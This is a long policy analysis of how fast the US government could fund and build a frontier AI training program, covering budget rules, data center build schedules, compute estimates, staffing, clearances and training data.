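Each year the US president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress is supposed to pass 12 appropriations bills before the fiscal year begins in October. If it doesn't, it can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. Agencies generally can't start new programs under a continuing resolution, which is a serious obstacle to building a computing cluster.

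President Trump signed the current stopgap spending bill on September 2, and it runs through December 11, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. By the end of November, the House had passed three of the 12 annual appropriations bills and the Senate had passed none. If funding lapses, the government will shut down for the third time in 2026.

Another stopgap is more likely than a full budget. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expects one lasting until February or March. The White House has asked for one until March 31, with exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs that cannot wait. Those named in Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) include $2 billion for NASA's Artemis program, $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $20 billion for submarines,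 but nothing for Genesis or the AI Arsenal. The delay could be long. In fiscal 2025 the military spent an entire year under a stopgap for the first time.

An agency can spend money only for the purpose Congress approved. Lackey, whose company Onebrief sells AI planning software to the military, says commands buy most such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, drained those accounts. Procurement law also normally requires open competition for large purchases, and a losing bidder can file a protest that may delay the work for about three months.

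### Faster routes

In June 2026, the White House asked for an $87.6 billion supplemental, mainly for defense. A supplemental is an extra appropriation outside the annual cycle, usually for a war or disaster. According to Lackey, the request included no dedicated money for the AI software that the president ordered agencies that month to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Supplementals can move quickly, but at the end of November the parties were still fighting over money for the war.

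Loans need less money up front because federal budget rules count only their expected cost to taxpayers. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital has legal authority to lend up to $200 billion. The Department of War asked for $20 billion to cover the cost of that lending, which would be enough for the full $200 billion if the expected cost were 10% of the amount lent. The borrowers are companies, so a loan could speed up a private data center or chip factory, but the government would not own it.

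With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a supplier's future output, and the supplier uses the promise to raise private money. The 2027 request includes $23.6 billion for Defense Production Act purchases, loans and similar incentives, and microelectronics are among the eligible products. Purchase commitments help most when a supplier doubts that it will find buyers, and Nvidia has little reason to doubt this.

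Other transaction agreements are contracts exempt from most procurement rules. The Pentagon uses them mainly for research and prototypes, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition. They could save months when a government program hires a lab or a data center builder, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

### Could a frightened Congress close the gap?

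Matching one lab's computing would take $15–30 billion a year, at most 3% of the Senate's defense bill. Congress has approved much larger sums quickly. In March 2020 it passed the roughly $2.2 trillion CARES Act two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. A crash program also has official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. And if a ban stopped commercial training, the government might not have to outbid anyone for chips, because the labs' chips would be partly idle.

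Recent experience is less encouraging. After a technical failure grounded flights nationwide in November 2026, the transportation secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control. Members of both parties were skeptical, and senior ones first wanted a detailed briefing on the cause, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The request was only days old, and grounded flights frighten people less than a war does, but the sum was close to the AI Arsenal's and every traveler could see the problem. The CARES Act is also a weak precedent, since it mostly paid out money and built very little. Appropriators wrote in the defense bill's explanatory statement that munitions, drones and similar priorities will not advance through "one-time infusions of cash alone".

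Private spending may keep rising too. Bank of America expects the largest data center companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors may not tolerate such spending for long. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of -$45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier.

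I think what Congress fears matters more than the amount of money. If Congress restricted the labs because it feared AI, it would then have to fund a government program to build the same thing. It would probably agree only if it feared a rival country's program more.

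## How long a government would need to build a frontier training cluster

xAI, the fastest builder so far, took about 15 months from the first land clearing to an estimated 946 MW at Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis. If Congress funded a government program, building a secure cluster of that size would probably take about three years, or a little under two if almost everything went well.

Builders measure these sites by IT power, the electricity the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly 20 to 40% to that at peak. With 2025 and 2026 chips, one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

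### The largest private clusters

| Site | Owner and users | H100-equivalents | IT power | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, with Anthropic and Cursor | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | complete |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft, with OpenAI | about 450,000 (April) | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

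The power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* and most of the chip figures from its changelog, *AI data centers updates*, both as of November 2026. Epoch infers many of these figures from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch also reports that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so by the time a government had matched today's largest site, a larger one would exist.

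xAI's first Colossus is the usual example of speed. The company had heard that the job would take two years and did it in 122 days, starting from a closed Electrolux factory, as CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* points out. That first phase had about 100,000 H100s, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. Doubling it took another five and a half months.

Colossus 2 also began next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a build log based on satellite images and company filings, puts the start of land clearing in February 2025, the first 239 MW in October, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. Quartz (2026) reported a target of 12 months to reach a gigawatt of total facility power, cooling included. On Epoch's figures, the site passed a gigawatt between 13 and 16 months after land clearing began.

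Most sites take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. Abilene's builder planned for two years. The later phases of a big site also tend to fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, but Epoch now expects the second quarter of 2028.

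The Department of Energy's fastest recent build was Lux, which opened to users a little over a year after its announcement. But Lux has only about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI added that much computing power about every four days, on average, while building Colossus 2. Lux was also installed at a laboratory that already had operators, power and a storage system built for the Frontier supercomputer. El Capitan took more than five years, from a contract in August 2019 to its inauguration in January 2025, partly because the department ordered it before its chips existed.

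### How long each step takes

| Step | Usual time | Fastest known |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | up to a year for a major air permit | weeks, with an existing building |
| New grid supply | about 5 years for a power project, 10 for a transmission line | under 8 months with on-site gas turbines |
| Turbines and transformers | years, with turbine orders backed up into the early 2030s | about 6 months (Colossus 2) |
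| Chips | several months of production, plus the queue | 110,000 within 8 months (Colossus 2) |
| Buildings and cooling | 1 to 2 years | 122 days, in an old factory |
| Network and bring-up | about 5 months after the roof is finished | 19 days from first rack to training, according to xAI |
| Security accreditation | no public figure at this scale | about 7 months for an existing machine |

A developer needs land, then construction and air permits. The air permit matters most if the site will generate its own power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that US law sets major permitting requirements for any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Diesel generators for a gigawatt site could reach that in a few hours, so companies burn natural gas and keep diesel for backup. xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly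 to get faster approval. Environmental groups are challenging its use of unpermitted turbines, according to the *xAI* page in Baxtel's data center directory.

Electricity is usually the slowest part. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article reposted on a personal website, is the source for the table's five-year and ten-year figures and for the turbine backlog. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data center connections. The source is weak, but companies are acting in ways that fit it. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 intend to build and run their own off-grid power. The Abilene site started on its own gas turbines, with a grid connection planned for later.

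A government that generates power on site has to wait for equipment makers instead of the utility. A site needs turbines to generate electricity, transformers to change its voltage, and switchgear to route it and cut it off in a fault. In recent years, large transformers have commonly taken two to four years to arrive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that the makers are reluctant to expand because a new factory takes decades to pay for itself. At usual profit margins, it is worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

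TSMC makes the processors for accelerators on silicon wafers, using its most advanced processes. In a step called advanced packaging, it then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only three companies make it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished chip, and expanding any of them means building or re-equipping factories.

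The chip order for a single site is manageable, though. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65% of the total from the five main chip designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. A one-gigawatt site would have taken about 40% of Nvidia's shipments, or five weeks of its output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so the same order would take a smaller share now. The chips already have buyers, so a government's wait depends mostly on its place in the queue.

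AI data centers differ from ordinary ones mainly in how they handle heat. A rack, or cabinet, of 72 Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Air alone can't remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers or fans outside. Meta has saved time on building shells by putting GPUs in tents in Ohio. Its Ohio site went from nothing in September 2025 to the equivalent of about 760,000 H100 chips in late May.

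Once the roof is on, crews install the racks, connect them and test the network. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation when it has no better evidence.

### What limits the speed of a build

Companies do most of these steps at the same time. They order chips and turbines before the walls are up, and they open the site in phases so they can use finished buildings while others are under construction. Adding up the usual duration of each step would therefore greatly overstate the total time.

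The log for Colossus 2 suggests that power and cooling set the pace. In early September 2025 the site had enough chillers for 200 MW, but xAI had not fully connected the turbines. By October 19 the turbines looked connected, and Epoch dates the first cluster to that day. Computing power then stayed flat through mid-January while crews installed the next cooling equipment. It had doubled by April, when the first large array of fans was running. Chip deliveries may also have been late, which satellite images would not show. Still, a company with a large enough chip order seems to wait mostly for electricity and cooling.

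Unlike xAI, a government would need security officials to approve the building, the network and the procedures for using them before anyone loaded secret data. The officials check who built the rooms, where the equipment came from and whether signals could leak out. Much of this can overlap with construction if the builders follow the rules from the start, but the final inspection has to wait for a finished system.

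The closest public comparison is Venado at Los Alamos, which was running OpenAI's models on a classified network about seven months after the laboratory agreed to move the machine there. Venado already existed, and its site had guards and cleared staff. El Capitan, the largest publicly known classified computer, uses about 30 MW, so a gigawatt site would use more than 30 times as much power. Epoch AI says that such a site takes thousands of workers from many organizations to build, and that vetting them all is hard. It adds that cooling equipment makes these sites easy to spot from space, which is why it calls the Manhattan Project comparison "somewhat inapt".

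### Epoch's "AI Manhattan Project"

The most detailed public estimate of what a crash program could build is Berg and Ho's July 2025 calculation. They define the program as one that the US government starts, that pools private AI resources such as computing power, and whose spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

They estimate the computing power in two ways. An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years would, as already calculated, buy a run of 1.2×10^29 FLOP. The other route extends the trend in Nvidia's sales. It starts from about $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States, after depreciation, and adds about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the total comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents. If the program used all of them for 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds), in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% of peak speed, the run would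 be:

27×10^6 × 2×10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.9×10^29 FLOP

That matches the headline figure of 2×10^29, although the article also gives about 3×10^29 for the same chips. The headline figure is about 400 times the training compute of Grok 4 and nearly 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

They estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average demand, and argue that the country could supply it. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027, and building enough of them for this project might cost about $8 billion. Alternatively, the government could expand the sites at Abilene and Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking power from nearby plants. That power would equal about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

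How long a government would need depends mainly on whether it can consolidate existing chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting those chips under one organization would multiply the computing power behind the largest project by four or five. That alone would move the frontier forward by about a year. The program they describe would mostly gather machines that companies were going to buy anyway.

They acknowledge that a national project might come about during a war, perhaps over Taiwan, when Nvidia would be less likely to be able to supply all the chips, and that enormous orders would raise prices. They also note that developers have to scale up in stages, with trial runs to find problems before the main one, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected.

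### What has happened since

Private companies have already supplied the money, since the four largest spenders' capex plans for 2026 come to about three times Apollo's share. Chip supply has kept pace. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The main designers were shipping about 4.5 million a quarter. Even without growth in shipments, the total would have passed 27 million around September, though not all of those chips are in the United States.

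The power estimate looks far too low. The Decoder reports that those 15 million needed over 10 GW, and at the same rate 27 million would need at least 18 GW. Colossus 2's ratio of chips to IT power implies about 23 GW. Much of the difference arises because Berg and Ho multiplied the chips' power by the same 40% utilization that they used for speed, but a site has to be able to supply its equipment at peak. Without that factor, their estimate would be 18.5 GW. Newer chips will do more per watt, which would bring the total down somewhat.

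No single site could hold such a cluster by the end of 2027. Fairwater, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. The training run would need at least eight sites of that size, with extra networking between them and more points of failure. It would also use most of the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI expects all US AI data centers to need by late 2027.

Consolidation hasn't started, and it would be very disruptive. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A typical frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity, according to *AI in 2030*. This program would use the whole US stock for more than three months, and customers would lose their AI services while it ran. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 still looks physically possible across many sites, but the government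 would have to take control of most of the industry within the next few months, which is very unlikely.

### What a government can and cannot speed up

A government can provide land and shorten its own paperwork. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have space and restricted access, and Paducah once housed a uranium enrichment plant that used enormous amounts of electricity.

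Faster permits haven't yet led to machines being delivered quickly. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* presented Equinox and Solstice as following President Trump's order to speed up federal permits for data centers. Equinox needed only 10,000 chips and space at an existing laboratory, but it still appears to have missed its delivery date, for reasons other than permits.

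Priority orders under the Defense Production Act are more powerful. The government attaches a rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill that order before its other customers' orders. The supplier also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a power plant reaches the company that makes the turbine blades. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority, called AAA. Berg and Ho note that the government used the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they think it would also allow the government to requisition power generation.

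A rating changes who gets a turbine, but not how many the factory makes. That hardly matters for a single gigawatt site, which needs only a small part of a year's output and makes other customers wait a little longer. It matters much more for a program on Epoch's scale, which would already take nearly all of the output. The government could also pay for new turbine or transformer factories by guaranteeing purchases for decades. That would ease the manufacturers' main worry, but the factories would come too late for a first cluster.

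The act gives the government less power over the stages of chipmaking that are hardest to expand. Washington can order Nvidia to serve it first, but it can't order SK Hynix to make more memory in South Korea or TSMC to open another packaging plant in Taiwan, although both might agree to do so. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, new accelerators would become scarce for everyone, and a priority rating wouldn't help. The chips already in American data centers would be the only large supply.

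### Taking over an existing cluster

A government that took over an existing site would skip the slowest steps. Each of the three largest sites already has power, cooling, a network and crews who know how to run it. One campus has several buildings, so the government wouldn't need all of it. The first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Solstice would have if Argonne ever builds it with Blackwell chips.

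A cluster can switch users fairly easily. SpaceXAI owns both Colossus sites, but Anthropic now uses them, and it moved into Colossus 2 in June 2026 as the latest expansion came online. A government team would need to do more than a commercial tenant. It would have to remove the other users' data, replace some of the staff, cut outside connections and then get the site accredited. Because thousands of workers without security clearances built these sites, inspectors might insist on opening walls or replacing equipment. Based on Venado's seven months, a reasonable guess for this conversion is six to twelve months, though some classified programs might never accept such a building.

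A government could hide its use of an existing site more easily than a new one. Satellites can show that a large data center exists, but Epoch AI says that outsiders often can't tell who is using the computers inside. Satellite images would show a new government cluster being built, while a commercial campus would look the same after a government took over computers there. The customers who lost access would still notice the change.

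### A schedule for a secure 1 GW cluster

Suppose the government wants a cluster with one gigawatt of IT power, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, at a new site suitable for classified work. At the Frontier Data Centers Hub's rate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost almost as much as the Pentagon's $46 billion AI Arsenal request. Build time here is measured from when the money is available and a contractor is ready to sign.

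In the best case, a government matches xAI's pace and needs two months for site and contracts, 16 months for construction and three months for final security work, a total of 21 months. In the likely case, it needs six months to choose a site and settle contracts, the 24 months planned at Abilene for construction and six months for accreditation, a total of three years.

| Step | Best case | Likely case |
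|---|---|---|
| Site, permits, contracts | months 0–2 | months 0–6 |
| Power equipment | ordered in month 0, running in months 10–18 | ordered by month 6, running in months 20–30 |
| Chip deliveries | months 8–17 | months 18–29 |
| Buildings and cooling | months 2–17 | months 6–29 |
| Network and bring-up | months 9–18 | months 19–30 |
| Final security approval | months 18–21 | months 30–36 |
| First 250 MW in classified use | month 13 | month 26 |
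| Full cluster in classified use | month 21 | month 36 |

The security figures are the least certain, because there is no public example at this size. Both cases assume that priority orders get the program its turbines; in the ordinary queue, it could wait until the 2030s. The likely case doesn't include delays from a stopgap budget that blocks new programs or from a losing bidder's protest, either of which could add months. With a start in January 2027, the full cluster would be ready in October 2028 in the best case and January 2030 in the likely one.

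The finished cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days at the efficiency estimated for xAI's cluster. The first 250 MW could do it in about five weeks, so the program could start training before the whole site was complete. But it would then have to do secret work next to a construction site with thousands of workers, and security officials might not allow that until construction ended.

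## Researchers, engineers and know-how

A government with a finished cluster would still need a team that could train a frontier model on it. A few hundred people would probably be enough. But federal rules on pay and secrecy make it hard to hire people who have done this work before.

### How large a training team is

Company headcounts greatly overstate the number of people needed to build frontier AI, because they include sales and product staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. These totals are hard to compare with Google's, because many of Google's support staff work outside its AI division (Epoch AI, *AI companies*).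 OpenAI was much smaller when it trained GPT-4. It had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released the model, according to The Information.

Author lists are a better guide to the size of the training team, although they can include people who helped only briefly. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, 31 of whom appear on all seven. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 90 contributors to a Chinese open-weight model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), on an American open-weight model, lists 23 authors from two companies, plus the data team of a third. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) names 35 people who worked on data alone, including David Bellamy of the UAE's Institute of Foundation Models.

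| Team | People | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before GPT-4's release | 375 | all employees, February 2023 |
| DeepSeek | 356 | authors of seven papers, 31 of them on every paper |
| Step 3.5 Flash | over 90 | listed contributors |
| K2-Horizon | 35 | data work only |
| Trinity Large | 23 | named authors, without the outside data team |

Meta's teams are larger. *The Llama 4 Herd* (Adcock, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors alphabetically by first name, with more than 60 between Aaron and Andrei, so the full list probably has many hundreds of names.

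Trinity Large is a weak guide to the frontier because it was a small run. Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text) times the number of tokens:

6 × 13×10^9 × 17×10^12 ≈ 1.3×10^24 FLOP

In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, its staff said GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people to build, but that five to ten could by then retrain GPT-4. Most of the effort goes into working out how to train a model for the first time.

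A reasonable guess for a state team is 300 to 500 technical staff, including 30 to 100 who have trained large models before. The full team would be about 3 to 5% of the combined OpenAI and Anthropic headcounts above.

No US agency appears to publish how many of its employees have trained a large model, and the intelligence agencies keep their staffing secret. Los Alamos has more than 15,000 employees, about three times as many as Anthropic. Its supercomputer specialists have useful skills, but few are likely to have trained a language model on tens of thousands of chips. The Pentagon's AI staff mainly need to know how to choose, test and adapt the models it buys.

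The economist Sebastien Laye argues in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepSeek is a strong counterexample. Johnston and Zegart found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. DeepSeek started in 2023 and released its V3 model in December 2024. A state that hired strong graduates might also need about a year and a half, slightly less than the best-case schedule for a secure gigawatt cluster. But it would need a smaller cluster for them to practise on, and DeepSeek's founder already had chips and engineers from his hedge fund.

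### Pay

Some top OpenAI researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, according to Fortune (2025). The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, has a maximum of just under $200,000, about a fiftieth as much. Agencies can pay up to about $250,000 for jobs they designate as critical, and more with the president's written approval.

The contractor-run laboratories have more freedom over pay, because staff at Los Alamos and Livermore work for the contractor and aren't on the federal pay scale. But the government limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse, to about $670,000 in 2025. The law allows narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills an agency needs. Hiring through a contractor under such an exception may be the simplest way to offer pay close to a commercial lab's, though the agency would have to defend multimillion-dollar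 salaries to Congress.

A program that could pay for the computing could also afford the staff. Even 300 people at $10 million each would cost $3 billion a year, or 10 to 20% of the $15–30 billion needed to match one leading lab's computing, and most of the team would earn far less. The harder problem would be paying newcomers 50 times as much as the weapons scientists working beside them.

The government can also borrow people from companies. A Pentagon exchange program lets company employees work in the department while their employer keeps paying them. This works only while the employer is willing, and a lab that could no longer train frontier models would have less reason to lend its best researchers. Staff on loan may also own shares in their company, which creates a conflict of interest when they advise the government on whether to restrict that company.

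Governments can also bring in experts as reserve officers. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technologists with ties to Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. They committed to about 120 hours a year, which is enough time to advise but not to train a model.

Hiring from a lab can also be slow. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces noncompete clauses that keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, while still paying their full salary. It is unclear whether the clauses would cover a government program. California, where many of the labs are based, generally doesn't enforce such clauses.

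### Clearances and citizenship

A background check can take "months, even years", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The government took around eight months on average to grant new Top Secret clearances in 2024 and 2025, and some people can start earlier on an interim clearance. If a program began the checks when it ordered its chips, most of the staff would have clearances before a new cluster was ready. The delay would matter more if the government took over an existing site, which might take only six to twelve months to convert.

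Nationality is a harder obstacle because only US citizens can hold a security clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can receive a limited authorization, but it goes no higher than Secret. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, say that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, but their summary gives no number. AI Frontiers cites a figure from the think tank MacroPolo that nearly 50% of top-tier researchers are originally from China. That figure probably overstates the problem because it is based on where people took their first degree, and some of them have since become US citizens.

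Visa records suggest a smaller share at Anthropic. The company had 219 approvals for H-1B visas, the main US work visa for specialists, between fiscal 2021 and 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. That equals about 4% of its current staff. But the count leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, who can't hold clearances either, and the share may be much higher among senior researchers.

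The Manhattan Project relied heavily on European refugees. To recruit from abroad today, the government could speed up citizenship for the people it wants most. An existing law lets people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security naturalize early, but it covers only five a year. Congress could raise that limit. Current policy makes foreign recruitment more expensive. Since September 2025, employers have had to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, a requirement that now runs to September 2027.

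A program could also limit how many people need a clearance. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most lab work would not need direct access to the full model's weights (its trained parameters). The strictest protections could apply to a small group. Uncleared researchers, including foreigners, could test training methods on public data and pass the results to a cleared team, which would greatly ease the nationality problem. But the program would be harder to hide, and a large group doing frontier experiments in the open would closely resemble the labs the government had just restricted.

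### Willingness to work in secret

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. In the migration scenario, a ban would stop startups from training frontier models too, so researchers who wanted to continue that work would have to join the government or move abroad. This would make recruitment easier than it is now, though researchers could still improve existing products, work in finance or retire on their shares.

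Politics would deter some researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. More recently, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought restrictions on some military uses of its models. Anthropic has warned investors that the government could take immigration action against its staff, but has not reported any. Researchers who had supported a ban because they thought the work was dangerous would be especially unlikely to continue it in secret.

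Still, the program would need only about one in 20 or 30 of the people at the two largest independent US labs. Experience matters more than headcount. If the few people who know how to keep a large training run stable refused to join, hundreds of others might not make up for them.

Laye describes a 2025 forecasting workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which six forecasters and five policy experts were very skeptical that the government could directly manage a large project like those of the Cold War. They cited the specialized, scattered talent and the private sector's entrenched lead. They were judging conditions at the time, when commercial labs were free to compete, not what would follow a ban.

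### What the papers leave out

Developers publish model designs more often than their full data recipes. A recipe specifies which text to use, how to filter it, what proportions to mix it in and when to change the mixture. K2-Horizon had 11 people working on data for pretraining, which teaches a model from a broad collection of text. It had 17 on data for mid-training, a later stage with more selective material, and 30 on data for post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and do tasks. Some people worked on more than one stage.

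Training stability is also hard to learn from papers. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If the software that chooses between them, the router, sends too much text to some experts, the others learn little. Each expert therefore has a number, its bias, that the training software raises or lowers to balance the load. Arcee, the company that led the project, had used a standard published method for its smaller models:

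change in bias = γ × sign(average load − this expert's load)

The sign is +1 for an underused expert and −1 for an overused one. The bias therefore moves by the same amount, γ, whether the expert is slightly or badly out of balance, so it keeps overshooting. Early runs of Trinity Large had an unstable router, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected this method. They replaced it with a version that takes smaller steps near the target:

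change in bias = λ × tanh(2 × (average load − this expert's load) / average load)

The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and never exceeds 1. An expert whose load is 1% below average is therefore adjusted by only about 2% of the largest possible step, λ. The team also averaged each step with earlier ones to reduce noise. A simpler version without the cap balanced the loads quickly at first but caused instability later in training, so a team that stopped its tests early would have chosen the wrong method.

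Other problems came from copying published work. A rule for splitting long numbers took minutes to process some documents. A tokenizer (software that divides text into tokens) cut the number of English tokens by about 29% but didn't improve the model. All three Trinity models still finished training without a sudden jump in error.

Larger clusters have more hardware failures. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 200,000 would stop about every 15 minutes. A state team would need software that finds the faulty machine and restarts the run automatically, and engineers who could tell a broken GPU from a software bug. The GPT-4.5 team traced several apparently separate faults to one bug in the addition function of PyTorch, a standard software library.

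Even experienced labs sometimes fail to train the model they planned. Meta announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 while it was still in training, then delayed it because its engineers had reportedly struggled to improve it enough. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. There have probably been other failures, since companies have little reason to publicize them. A new government team should expect to fail at least once, and a second attempt at a frontier model could add months.

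### How much open models replace

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The lag in cyber capabilities, which would matter to a military or intelligence agency, was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A state team with a downloaded model would therefore start close behind the frontier.

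The weights give the team a working model and a design to copy. They don't show which data mixtures the developer rejected or how it rescued a failing run, and the team would need that knowledge to train a better model. Published methods can fill much of this gap, as they did for Trinity Large. Its small team of developers took parts of the design from DeepSeek, trained two smaller models first to test the recipe, and found the remaining problems itself. But no team of that size is publicly known to have done the same at Grok 4's scale, where each mistake would cost much more.

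A latecomer can also copy a model's behavior by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The article says these customers probably include other AI labs training on its models' responses. A government could do this too, as long as the model remained available.

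### When AI does part of the research

AI tools may reduce the number of people needed. In February 2025, insiders at frontier labs told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

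Anthropic sells the tool its figures describe, and writing more code is different from making more discoveries. Both labs have also kept hiring, and so far they seem to be using AI to attempt more work with more people. Anthropic wants to go further. According to thezvi, its core business plan is "closing the loop", in which its models help build their successors, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

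A state team would have worse AI tools than the labs, so it would fall behind even if it began with equal computing power and talent. The newest model known to run at Los Alamos, o3, dates from 2025. An air-gapped team can't use a lab's newest model over the internet, and open-weight models are months behind the labs' best when they are released. If better tools let a lab work twice as fast, it would do a year of the state team's work in six months.

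If the government obtained a lab's best internal model, it would have the same help. The model could write code, run routine experiments and look for bugs, so the 30 to 100 experienced people might be enough without several hundred others. Those people would still need to choose which experiments to run and recognize when the model was wrong. Running the model as agents would also take a lot of computing power, leaving less of the cluster for training.

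## Training data open to classified programs and to commercial labs

A classified program could copy most of the text that frontier models learn from. Developers who publish the size of their training sets report a few hundred terabytes, according to *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the US think tank IFP. Staff could carry that much into a closed facility on a few dozen hard drives. The program would find it much harder to replace what the commercial labs learn from hundreds of millions of users.

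### What goes into a current model

| Ingredient | Could a classified program have it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | yes | copy free archives and refresh them |
| Books and licensed archives | partly | buy and scan books, negotiate its own licenses |
| Code | yes | copy public code, add the agencies' own |
| Synthetic text | yes | generate it inside with an open-weight model |
| Expert-written answers | yes, at a price | pay the labs' suppliers, or use cleared staff |
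| Graded tasks | partly | buy what is on general sale, build the rest |
| Records of mass use | no | collect a much smaller set from government users |

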